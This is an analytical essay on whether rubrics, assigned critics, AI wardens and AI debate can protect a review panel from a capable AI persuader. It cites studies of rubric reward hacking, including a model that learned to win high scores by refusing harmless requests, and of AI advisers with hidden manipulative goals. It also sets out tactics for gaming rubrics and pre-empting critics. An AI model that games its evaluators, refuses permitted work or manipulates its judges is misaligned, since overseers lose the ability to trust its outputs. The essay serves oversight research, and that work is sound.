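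When the judges in this version could check nothing, they were right 52% of the time, slightly less often than if they had rejected every hand. When the sender had to reveal one card, they were right 77% of the time. Letting the judge choose the card instead gave 78%, which was not a significant improvement. If everyone had followed the strategies that Glazer and Rubinstein identified, the judges would have been right 81% of the time.

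Burdea and colleagues also worked out a judge's best strategy against the senders' actual play. A judge who accepted only when the sender claimed a good hand and revealed a 7 or higher would have earned more than 99% of the best possible payoff. Judges made their errors where the model predicts. When senders chose the card, judges accepted 68% of the bad hands that contained a 7 or higher, but only 14% of the other bad hands.

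These results support the model's account of selective evidence, but they don't test a published rule, since the judges never announced one. Choosing which of two cards to show also takes little skill. Senders who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time, so a far more capable player could hardly have chosen better.

Capability matters more if the persuader can fake its evidence. Suppose every persuader whose values are both below 2/3 tries to fake a passing value, and each fake escapes detection with probability f. The judge's error then rises from 1/6 to 1/6 + f/3. If one fake in ten succeeds, the error is 20%. If one in four succeeds, it is 25%, which cancels the entire gain from raising the threshold from 1/2 to 2/3. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2012 model of persuaders with limited ability does not assume checkable evidence at all.

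Nobody on the waterworks staff can repeat the system's simulations. The panel could publish a high threshold and reject by default, but the flood score would still depend on a number the system supplied. To use a rule like Glazer and Rubinstein's, the panel would have to pay an outside laboratory to rerun at least the simulation the system chose to rely on.

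## Whether a fixed rubric can be satisfied without merit

The 2/3 threshold works because a persuader cannot show a value that it does not have. Most rubrics lack this guarantee. A rubric protects judges only to the extent that its items are harder to meet for unsound claims than for sound ones. If both kinds are equally likely to pass, judges learn nothing from a pass, however demanding the rubric looks. Critics expect a capable persuader to make unsound claims pass as easily as sound ones, while defenders think that well-chosen items prevent this.

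Whether a proposal can satisfy a rubric item without merit depends largely on whether the item concerns the world or only the proposal's text. One item in the waterworks rubric is whether staff could go back to the old schedule within a day, which they can find out by trying. Another is whether the proposal names the ways it could fail. A capable system can list these about as easily for a bad schedule as for a good one.

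The other two questions are harder to classify. The panel can redo the arithmetic behind the savings, but this only shows that the savings follow from figures the system supplied. The flood question could concern either the world or the text, depending on what a judge accepts as enough for a score of 3.

### Conditions that tell a liar what to say

Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, study a judge who cannot check any claims. They begin with an example from a Tel Aviv bar. The hostess told a customer that once the bar was full, only people meeting a friend inside could get in. The customer then claimed to have a friend inside, and later admitted that without the hostess's explanation, they would not have known which lie to tell.

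In the model, the judge first publishes a codex. This is a set of conditions of the form "if these things are true of you, then this must be true as well", and the judge promises to accept anyone whose answers break none of them. The persuader has a true profile, which is a list of yes-or-no facts that nobody else can verify, and may report a false one. Inventing a false profile that fits is difficult, and Glazer and Rubinstein assume that the persuader goes about it like this:

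1. It checks whether the truth satisfies the codex. If so, it tells the truth.
2. If not, it takes one or more conditions that the truth breaks, changes the answers as those conditions demand, and checks the new profile against the whole codex.
3. If the new profile also breaks a condition, it returns to the truth and tries another change.
4. If no change works, it tells the truth and the judge rejects it.

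In one of their examples, a judge wants to find people who have the same attitude, positive or negative, to all three scenarios. Two of the eight possible profiles are consistent in this way, and each of the following codexes accepts exactly those two.

- Codex A requires the second and third answers to match the first.
- Codex B requires the second answer to match the first, and the third to match the second.
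- Codex C arranges the scenarios in a circle. Whenever two neighbouring answers differ, going clockwise, the next answer must match the later of the two.

Codex A leads someone whose true attitudes are positive, negative, negative to copy their first answer twice, and they pass. Under codex B, the truth breaks only the condition on the second answer. They change that answer to positive, find that the third no longer matches it, and give up. Under codex C, the same change gives positive, positive, negative, which breaks a different condition. If they kept correcting their answers, they would go through all six inconsistent profiles and return to the truth. Glazer and Rubinstein call this a "circle of lies".

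| How the persuader searches | Inconsistent profiles that pass codex A | Codex B | Codex C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes one round of changes from the truth | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Keeps revising, as if each new profile were the truth | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Tries all eight profiles | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The wording of a rule therefore matters a great deal against a persuader of limited ability, even when it doesn't change which answers the rule accepts. Codex C also holds against a persuader that is merely persistent, but it fails completely against one that stops following the hints and checks all eight profiles. Suppose half of the applicants are consistent. If one inconsistent applicant in ten searches every profile, 91% of those who pass codex C are consistent. If all of them do, the figure is 50%, the same as before the test.

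Glazer and Rubinstein have in mind a persuader who is short of time and has no expert advice, such as a patient asking a doctor for a treatment. An AI system that can test its answers privately before submitting any is a different case. Even a rubric with 20 yes-or-no items has only about a million possible profiles, which a computer can go through quickly.

A much larger codex might be harder to satisfy by lying. Glazer and Rubinstein mention earlier work that connects lying to the computer science problem of deciding whether any set of answers satisfies a given collection of conditions. No known method solves every large case quickly. An honest applicant doesn't have to solve it, because true answers already satisfy the conditions. A liar may face a similar problem when an investigator asks for thousands of raw measurements that have to agree with one another. Four questions scored from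 0 to 5 impose far fewer constraints.

Glazer and Rubinstein also tested the model on people from more than 30 countries who had taken a course in game theory. The participants said whether they went to bed before midnight, which of two cakes they preferred and whether they were born on an odd or even day. They then imagined a lottery open only to people whose answers met all six conditions, though the organisers could not check whether the answers were true. Of the participants whose original answers already met the conditions, 80% gave qualifying answers. So did 54% of those whom the conditions guided towards a qualifying lie, and 36% of the rest, whom the conditions should have kept out.

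Lying took longer than telling the truth. The median successful participant needed 125 seconds if the truth fitted the codex and 317 seconds if they had to lie without a useful hint from it. Under another codex, which only truthful people should have passed, 81% of people whose true answers fitted succeeded, as did 34% of the others. If those groups were equally large, about 70% of the people who passed would have deserved to. The difficulty of lying gave the organisers real protection, but about a third of the people they wanted to exclude still passed, and doing so mainly required a few minutes' thought.

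### Messages that cannot be false

The outcome changes when the persuader can hide facts but cannot misstate them. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, compared persuaders under this restriction with persuaders who could misstate facts, in an experiment with 384 students. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. A sender could then send the receiver the message "red", "blue" or nothing, and the receiver guessed the colour. The receiver earned $2 for a correct guess, and the sender earned $2 if the receiver guessed red, whatever the ball's colour.

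In half of the treatments, the sender could send any message. In the others, the software blocked false messages, so a sender with a blue ball could only report that it was blue or send the empty message.

In this experiment, the sender made a commitment and the receiver announced no rule. Before a ball was drawn, the sender showed the receiver a plan that set how often each colour would lead to each message. After seeing the ball, the sender could secretly revise the plan. The public plan decided the message with a probability of 20%, 80% or 100%, depending on the treatment, and otherwise the revised plan decided it. The computer matched players with new partners after each round. They played 25 rounds, and the analysis uses the last ten.

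Fréchette and colleagues measured how much information the senders gave by working out how a perfectly rational receiver would guess and correlating those guesses with the colour of the ball. A correlation of 1 means the messages revealed the colour every time, and 0 means they were useless.

| Chance that the public plan decides the message | False messages blocked: observed (predicted) | False messages allowed: observed (predicted) |
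|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.00 (0.00) |
| 80% | 0.85 (0.57) | 0.32 (0.50) |
| 100% | 0.77 (0.50) | 0.34 (0.50) |

The setting in the first row most resembles a persuader that can submit any proposal it likes. Messages there revealed almost everything when false ones were blocked and nothing when they were allowed. Senders could stay silent, but a rational receiver who knows that a sender with a red ball could always announce it will treat silence as a sign that the ball is blue.

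The last row is less reassuring than it looks. In theory, a fully committed sender gives the same information under both rules. When false messages are blocked, the sender's best plan is to send the empty message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. An empty message then comes from a red ball exactly half the time, so guessing red is as good as guessing blue. If the receiver guesses red, the sender wins two rounds in three, although only a third of the balls are red. The students revealed more than this plan would. Fréchette and colleagues attribute much of the gap to senders who played as if they were not committed to their plan. A more capable sender might not make that mistake. A panel can stop a sender from using empty messages this way by failing any proposal that leaves a checkable item blank.

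Requiring a persuader to declare its interests is a much weaker rule, because the declaration can be true while the advice is still misleading. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help people estimate the value of jars of coins, and paid some advisers more when the estimates were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when the experimenters disclosed this incentive than when they kept it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. The same researchers found a similar effect in later experiments. But the result depends on the setting. Sunita Sah, in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), found that disclosure could make advice less biased where advisers were expected to put their clients first.

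### AI systems trained to meet a rubric

Developers now use rubrics to train AI systems in subjects that have no answer key. The system answers a question, an AI judge marks the answer against a list of criteria, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common. The system adapts to the rubric without having to read it, and researchers can see whether merit rises with the score.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained systems on medical and scientific questions, using either a cheap judge or a stronger, more expensive one. When an answer newly earned credit on a rubric item, they measured how often three leading models from different companies all rejected that credit. With the cheap judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed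 between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

A judge that applies the rubric correctly can still reward worse answers. The three reference models compared medical answers from the system trained under the stronger judge with answers from the untrained system. They chose the trained system on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the untrained system on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

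The contents of the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the marks were for including something in an answer, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% were for making a correct statement or avoiding a fault. During training, the share of items the systems met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly for the second. This is a correlation, and the researchers trained only one system in each configuration, but it is what one would expect if mentioning a topic is easier than getting it right.

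*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal in medical advice and traces much of it to the way judges add up marks. Training a small model on rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by doctors and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in a long text.

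If a rubric simply adds up points, a reminder to drink water can earn as much as the decision to send someone to hospital, and the reminder is far easier to produce. The researchers therefore grouped the criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it and avoided a named failure. The score on the doctors' criteria recovered to 36.8, and the rubric score rose to 35.0. Making the answers 42% shorter improved the score on the doctors' criteria almost not at all. The improved model still scored well below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria, although the untrained model scored high partly because it gave cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics asked for.

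*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) reports the same kind of trade-off within a single rubric, where scores on some dimensions of quality fell systematically as the total rose.

Training on a rubric does not always work against merit. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the trained system in dialogue and on nearly every writing task, but they disagreed about science. A rubric may work well where the features it lists are most of what people want from the answer, and badly where one decision outweighs everything else. The waterworks panel faces the second situation, though it requires a score of at least 3 on every question, so good savings cannot make up for a missing flood test as they could under a total score.

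Other experiments concern the judge's errors more than gaps in the rubric. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained other systems to earn high marks from the small judges. When the small judges gave a mark straight away, the systems learned to earn nearly full marks from them, but their marks from the stronger judge fell. Giving one of these small judges a rubric for each question raised its agreement with the stronger judge from 87.8 to 89.7 (100 would be perfect agreement), but the same thing happened.

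Systems trained under small judges that reasoned before giving a mark also scored highly with the stronger judge, which at first suggested that the problem was solved. When the researchers read the most successful system's answers, they found that it had learned to mislead both judges. In the more than 100 answers they inspected, it consistently refused harmless requests and still received high marks. It also won about 90% of comparisons with a Google model on a creative-writing benchmark judged by an OpenAI model that had not been used in the training. The stronger judge still failed to detect the pattern after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to warn about it.

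This system was a small model, weaker than the judges it misled, but it had a lot of practice. It trained for up to 1,200 rounds with at least a thousand answers in each, so the judge marked more than a million answers. The earlier waterworks calculation allowed the persuader only 20 drafts. Two other small models trained in the same way did not do as well on the benchmark. People who read the answers could easily see the trick, because the essay was missing, but a panel could not count on a trick in a water-treatment plan being that obvious.

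### What checking, hiding and revising cost

Defenders can partly attribute these failures to poor rubrics and cheap judges, both of which a panel can improve. Better checking does help. Mahmoud and colleagues found about a seventh as many wrongly credited items under the stronger judge. In comparisons without the rubric, overall quality still fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weaker judge. The stronger judge also cost substantially more to run. Liu, Yu and colleagues needed as many machines for their reasoning judges as for the training itself. Having the judges compare answers in pairs, instead of marking each one separately, made training take about six times as long.

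At the waterworks, the equivalent cost is the outside laboratory's bill. The panel can reduce it by publishing every item but choosing which ones to check only after the proposal arrives, much as the court tossed a coin over the lawyer's two witnesses. Suppose a rubric has ten checkable items, an applicant with an unsound proposal has faked two of them, and a check always exposes a fake. The laboratory will then find at least one fake 53% of the time if it checks three items at random, and 78% of the time if it checks five. An honest applicant is no worse off, since they can prepare for all ten.

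A panel can also keep some items secret. In the earlier calculation, with 20 independent drafts, nearly all of 100 sound proposals and 88 of 100 unsound ones passed. Suppose the panel adds a secret item that 80% of the sound proposals and 20% of the unsound ones meet. About 80 sound and 18 unsound proposals now pass, so a proposal that passes has an 82% chance of being sound, up from 53%. However, the panel rejects 20 sound proposals for omitting something it never asked for, and it can't explain those rejections without revealing the item. Once the system infers the item, perhaps from a few verdicts, most of the benefit is lost.

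Secret items may be more useful for auditing a rubric than for deciding individual cases. The doctors' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* exposed a decline that the rubric score had hidden. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge for a similar purpose. Every 20 rounds of training, the usual judge and a stronger one from a different family of models mark the same answers, and the researchers track how far the usual judge's marks exceed the stronger one's. A waterworks could ask a better-funded panel to re-mark a sample of its decisions each year. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), *Rubric Dropout* also removes some criteria at random at every training step, so that the system never works towards the same rubric twice.

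*RubricArmor* tries to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. It mentions recent benchmarks that test rubrics with misleading answers to impossible tasks, where no answer deserves to pass. The waterworks could run a similar test by writing proposals for schedules it knows are unsafe and scoring them with the rubric. Those proposals would have to be as good as the ones a capable system would write, or the test will make the rubric look more reliable than it is.

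Regular revision also has drawbacks. Scores from before and after a change can't be compared, honest applicants have to learn the new requirements, and the panel has to test the new version before trusting it. A revision also addresses only the faults that someone has noticed. Even a known fault can survive several attempts at repair, as one did in the experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues despite repeated warnings to the judge.

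Making the rubric longer and stricter takes less effort, but it hurts sound proposals most if the system can satisfy each new item anyway. If a sound proposal has a 95% chance of meeting each item, independently of the others, it fully satisfies a four-item rubric 81% of the time and a ten-item rubric only 60% of the time.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding items that penalise particular faults, but they note that it is easy to list what a good answer should include and much harder to list every way an answer can mislead. The waterworks could add a fifth question asking whether the proposal contains any misleading claims, but the engineer, the finance officer and the doctor would still have to find them.

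## Whether an assigned critic can be answered in advance

In the waterworks protocol, the devil's advocate is mainly responsible for finding misleading claims. The judges choose the advocate by lot after they vote privately. The AI system cannot predict who will draw the role, but it can guess the objections, because the rubric requires all three judges to ask about floods and heatwaves.

Suppose the simulations left out floods. On page 2 of the proposal, the system writes that reviewers may worry about this, then explains that floods reached the plant on only four days in ten years and that operators would return to the old schedule as soon as the water turned cloudy. Each judge reads this alone, and two vote to accept. The finance officer draws the role of advocate and objects to the omission. The engineer replies that page 2 covers it. She has no other objection ready, so the discussion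 moves on.

The answer on page 2 may be wrong, since floodwater might use up the chlorine before anyone notices a change in colour. But the finance officer would need to know some water chemistry to say so. In practice, page 2 has moved the burden of proof to her, because she now has to rebut an argument from a system that knows far more than she does instead of only pointing out a gap.

The lots create another problem. If two judges vote to reject, the advocate must argue for acceptance and will probably take the arguments from the proposal. When the source wants acceptance, the panel would do better to have the advocate always argue for rejection.

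### Critics who may not mean it

Because the role is assigned by lot, the other judges also know that the finance officer may not believe what she is saying. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether this matters. They compared a person who really disagreed with the majority with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to hold the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose beliefs participants did not know. The authentic dissenter outperformed all three on the quantity and quality of the solutions participants produced, so knowing that an advocate agreed with the assigned position did not make up for the assignment.

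Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes a related experiment in which a dissenter made the same arguments whether participants believed the dissent was sincere or thought the dissenter was playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. Each participant considered a compensation case and learned from a first ballot that two other people shared her preference for a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. The researchers had programmed all the arguments in advance. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted them and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

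Nemeth and colleagues report that, in an earlier comparison of the two kinds of dissent, the devil's advocate mainly seemed to strengthen people's original views. Nemeth suggested a reason in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*: real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, but nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending.

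These findings are compatible with the benefits of devil's advocacy that Valacich and Schwenk reported, since an assigned critic can be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth and colleagues did not study a persuader who had prepared for the critic, so their results show a weakness in the role that exists even when no one is trying to exploit it.

The waterworks could use its private votes to look for a sincere critic. If the doctor voted to reject, she could present the case against the proposal, and nobody would need to draw lots. The system could still answer her likely objections in advance, but she would have a reason to keep pressing if its answer did not satisfy her. This does not help when all three judges vote to accept an unsound proposal, which is when they most need a critic.

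### Two-sided messages and inoculation

Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it discusses opposing arguments and one-sided if it ignores them. In *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, O'Keefe (2002) summarises his earlier meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) comparing the two. In 42 studies, messages that refuted the opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages, with an average correlation of 0.08. In another 65 comparisons, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages, with a correlation of −0.05.

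Both effects are small. If half of all readers accept a claim, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 54% accept it after a message that refutes objections and 46% after a message that ignores them. If the message mentioned objections without refuting them, about 47.5% would accept the claim, compared with 52.5% if it ignored them. A persuader should therefore raise an objection only if it has an answer that the judges will find convincing.

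O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) re-analysed the effects of 30 choices that writers make when designing a message. For two-sided messages of both kinds together, the average correlation across 107 studies was −0.002, but they calculated that the effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. At the upper end, about 64% of readers would accept the two-sided message and 36% the one-sided one. The average is reassuring for a panel whose persuader follows a general recipe, but less so if the persuader can predict when an answer will work on these particular judges.

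Offering more evidence had a larger and more consistent effect, with an average correlation of 0.225 and a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.40. It was one of two choices out of the 30 whose range lay entirely above zero. A two-page limit would therefore weaken the system's case somewhat, because each paragraph answering the devil's advocate would leave less room for evidence.

These studies measured how persuasive the message was, not how well a critic does after the audience has read it. Research on inoculation is closer to that question. Inoculation means warning people about an argument and rebutting it before they meet it in full. In an early experiment, McGuire (1961) had people read messages of about 600 words that prepared them to defend a belief. Some messages supported the belief, while others refuted arguments against it. Participants then rated their agreement with statements of the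 belief on a 15-point scale.

More recent research examines inoculation against misinformation. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* discusses a re-analysis of 33 studies, with more than 37,000 participants, which found that inoculation made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. This contradicted an earlier re-analysis of only eight studies. The finding matters to a panel because a warning that only made judges more suspicious would lead them to accept fewer false claims but also to reject more true ones.

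The result does not show that inoculation always helps judges find the truth, because researchers in such studies use it to warn people about misleading material. The waterworks system could use the same technique against the doctor's sound objection by presenting a weak version of it and explaining why that version fails.

Inoculation therefore helps whoever reaches the judges first, and under the waterworks protocol that is the system. The panel could change the order by having an independent water chemist brief the judges before they open the proposal. The chemist might explain how simulations can leave out bad weather, or how a badly chosen comparison year can inflate savings. The panel would do better to keep the details of the briefing private until the proposal arrives, because a system that read them beforehand could answer those objections in advance too.

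### An adviser that follows the conversation

A devil's advocate has to object even when there is nothing wrong. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested an AI adviser that can stay silent unless it detects a problem. Their "warden" reads a conversation between a person and another AI system. After each message from that system, it either sends the person a private note or sends nothing. It can't block messages, and the person makes the final decision.

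The researchers recruited 120 people online. Each of them went through four scenarios in random order, talking with an AI system and making a decision in each:

- In the hiring scenario, they chose between two candidates, and a manipulative adviser favoured the weaker one.
- In the file scenario, they were setting up a website, and a manipulative coding assistant asked for access to their whole home directory.
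- In the business scenario, they chose a strategy to present to a board, and a manipulative colleague pushed a risky option with a worse likely payoff.
- In the investment scenario, they chose one of three funds, and a manipulative broker promoted one that charged high fees.

For each participant, the adviser had a hidden goal in two of the scenarios and gave honest help in the other two. Some participants had a warden in all four scenarios, and the rest had none. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the manipulator, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash played the warden.

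People made the choice the manipulator wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Both figures include people who would have made that choice without persuasion. The warden reduced the manipulator's success by 45 percentage points in the investment scenario, 39 in the file scenario and 38 in the business scenario. The reduction in the hiring scenario was only 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

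The warden also raised false alarms about honest advisers. When the adviser was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often, on average, than people without one. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often treated ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the person. In the investment scenario, it encouraged some people's wish to avoid the worst outcome and made an honest adviser's focus on average returns look suspicious.

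Whether the warden helps overall depends on how common manipulation is. In 100 conversations with a manipulator, the warden prevents about 35 bad decisions. In 100 conversations with an honest adviser, it causes about 9. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a warden is worth having only when at least one adviser in five is a manipulator. If yielding to a manipulator is five times as bad as rejecting good advice, the threshold falls to about one in 20.

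The experiment with people compared having a warden with having none, so it does not show whether the warden helped because it responded to the conversation. Wachowiak and colleagues investigated this in simulations, with AI models in place of the human participants. Manipulators succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could only send a fixed warning of risk. Several wardens also did better than a standing instruction telling the simulated participant to watch for manipulation, although the instruction was competitive.

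These comparisons favour a critic that responds to what someone has just written. But the simulated participants followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did, which may have exaggerated the value of detailed advice. False alarms were also worse in the main simulations, where the manipulator's success fell from 34.7% to 12.3% but honest advisers' success fell by 14.8 points.

A warden could help without being as capable as the manipulator. In the simulations, manipulators succeeded 13.5% of the time against wardens no more capable than the participant they protected, and 10.8% of the time against wardens as capable as the manipulator. Noticing pressure seems to take less ability than applying it well, at least when the manipulator isn't trying to hide it from a third party.

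The manipulator's instructions in these experiments did not mention the warden, so it had no reason to plan around one. The warden's instructions told it to look for signs including false urgency, guilt, suspicious claims and growing pressure after someone resists. A persuader that knew these signs could avoid most of them. Page 2 of the waterworks proposal, for example, puts no pressure on anyone, and a warden that knew nothing about floodwater might find nothing wrong with it.

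### What the critic achieves after being answered

Defenders can reply that the system would not have mentioned floods at all without the devil's advocate, so the judges at least see the objection, even though the system has answered it. Once the subject appears on page 2, the doctor can ask someone outside the panel whether the answer is right.

The benefit of answering the advocate in advance depends on how well the system can answer. Suppose an unsound proposal has one flaw. If the advocate raises it and the system has not answered it, the panel rejects the proposal 80% of the time. If nobody raises it, the panel accepts. If the system raises the flaw and answers it, the panel still rejects the proposal 30% of the time, whatever the advocate adds.

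| Situation | Chance of rejection if the system stays silent | Chance of rejection if it answers in advance | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devil's advocate | 0% | 30% | Stays silent |
| Obvious flaw, which the advocate finds 90% of the time | 72% | 30% | Answers |
| Obscure flaw, which the advocate finds 20% of the time | 16% | 30% | Stays silent |
| Obscure flaw, but the advocate looks for omissions and finds it 50% of the time | 40% | 30% | Answers |

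Answering an obvious flaw in advance cuts the chance of rejection from 72% to 30%, so the assigned critic loses more than half of their effect. But without a critic, the chance would have been zero. The system also behaves differently because it expects criticism, which helps the judges even if the critic only repeats what is already on page 2.

A predictable critic is weakest against the obscure flaw, because the system answers the objections it predicts the critic will raise and leaves out the rest. Careful answers to obvious questions may therefore make a proposal look more complete than it is. If the critic reads the proposal first and then searches for what it omits, the chance of rejection rises from 16% to 30%.

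A more capable system weakens this defence by writing better answers. If its answers reduced the chance of rejection to 10%, it would answer the flaw in all three cases with an advocate, and the panel would reject only 10% of these unsound proposals. Choosing the target late makes it harder for the system to hide a flaw, but it does not help a judge who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Other research supports parts of the defenders' reply. O'Keefe reports that people who think harder about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. A critic who makes the judges reread page 2 could therefore help even without a new objection, provided the judges can recognise a poor argument. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* compared devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry in 25 groups working on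 a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. An advocate at the waterworks would need to examine assumptions, since the whole proposal depends on which conditions the simulations included.

None of these researchers tested a human devil's advocate against a persuader that knew about the role and had prepared for it. We can therefore only estimate how much of a human critic's value remains against a prepared opponent, and the 30% in the table is an assumption.

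A panel can make preparation harder by not fixing the advocate's target until the proposal arrives, then giving the advocate several days and access to an outside expert. It can also bar the system from replying to a late objection. That would stop the system from explaining away a real flaw, but it would also stop an honest applicant from correcting a critic's mistake. If the panel allows a reply, the finance officer again has an answer she cannot assess, as on page 2.

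## Whether an equally capable opponent protects the judge

The finance officer would find the system's answer easier to assess if she had help from someone as capable as the system. In a debate, that help comes from a second AI system, which wins only if the first one loses. The waterworks might use one system that its developers reward when the panel adopts a schedule, and another that its developers reward when the panel rejects one. The second system could explain how floodwater uses up chlorine, and the reward would give it an incentive to do so.

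*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this contest as a way to train AI systems. Two systems answer the same question and exchange statements, then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this contest "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

A liar has to defend every part of a false story, while the opponent needs to show the judge only one flaw in it. If the judge votes against anyone caught lying, a liar facing a perfect opponent always loses. Irving, Christiano and Amodei therefore claimed that at every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own) both systems try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The judge can also infer that a claim is probably true if an excellent opponent can't refute it.

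An equally capable opponent is the most direct answer to the worry that a capable persuader will search through more messages, because the opponent also searches and knows the rules.

### What the argument needs

An opponent can protect the judge only if the two sides are similarly skilled. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that arguing for the truth adds a fixed amount to a debater's log odds of winning, and that any advantage in skill also adds to them.

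| Liar's lead in skill (log odds) | Honest side wins if truth is worth 1 | Honest side wins if truth is worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 48% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% |
| 2 | 27% | 17% |

If both sides improve by the same amount, nothing in the table changes, which is why debate is attractive as AI systems become more capable. But the model assumes that arguing for the truth remains as much of an advantage as persuaders improve, and this may be wrong.

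*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how well AI systems and people argued for true and false claims in conversation. The AI systems were more persuasive overall, but arguing for the truth helped them less than it helped people. When listeners were unsure of their own answer, an AI system's false claims persuaded them as well as its true ones. False claims did worse than true ones only when the listener was already confident of the truth. Listeners gave 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. A panel that knows little water chemistry is in much the same position as the unsure listeners. No opponent took part in these conversations, so the results show only how much the truth helps a persuader before anyone has pointed out the flaw in a false argument.

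The judge also has to understand the refutation. If the engineer can't follow the second system's explanation of floodwater chemistry, both systems will sound confident and expert to him, and he won't be able to tell which is right.

Finally, the judge's errors must not favour one side. The engineer's weakness for long documents does little harm if both systems can write them, but it does more if the rules let only one do so, or if the liar is more willing to pad its case.

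A strict penalty for lying can also punish honest debaters. The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were skilled but sometimes misread the story they were arguing about. A judge who automatically voted against anyone caught in a false statement would have treated these mistakes as lies.

An early experiment supported the argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI debaters argued for different answers to questions about a long passage that the judge could not see. Debate improved the judges' answers, and it worked better when the debaters were more persuasive. If greater skill mainly helped liars, we would expect debate to work worse with more persuasive debaters.

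The advantage was weaker when judges could read the passage themselves, so part of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence the judges lacked rather than exposing bad reasoning. Quoting evidence could still help the waterworks, because the panel hasn't seen the simulation files. But the second system would need access to those files; otherwise it could only criticise the first system's account of them.

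### When one advocate is better than the other

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, measured how far an AI judge's verdicts follow the better advocate. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so competent lawyers could defend either result.

Four AI models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case. Twenty judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then read the facts and one argument from each side. The two arguments always came from different advocates, and their sides were assigned at random. If the quality of the advocacy had no effect on a judge, each advocate would have won about half its cases before that judge.

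None of the judges did this. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won 63% of the time before one judge and over 90% before another, which are log odds of about 0.5 and 2.3. If the weakest advocate had been defending the truth, and this had added 1 to its log odds of winning, it would have won about 61% of the time before the first judge and 22% before the second.

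A judge may also resist good advocacy because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, was the least affected by the advocates' quality when it did minimal reasoning. But it changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, and 82% of the time when it read only an argument against its original view. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the larger of its two reasoning allowances, the figures were 11% and 7%.

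Better advocates don't necessarily make verdicts worse. Suttle and Lillis also had two of the models argue against copies of themselves, and gave one copy a summary of the lawyers' arguments from the real case. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins, so the judges responded at least partly to the legal content. There was no right answer to compare the verdicts with, and two law graduates who ranked pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs.

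These results still count against an unequal debate. If the waterworks hired a cheap opponent for an expensive system, the gap in capability could decide a close case. The panel could run each debate twice, reversing the order, and accept a proposal only if it won both times. About one debate in nine would then have no consistent verdict with a judge like Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than half would have none with GPT-5-nano.

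### Styles that exploit a judge's biases

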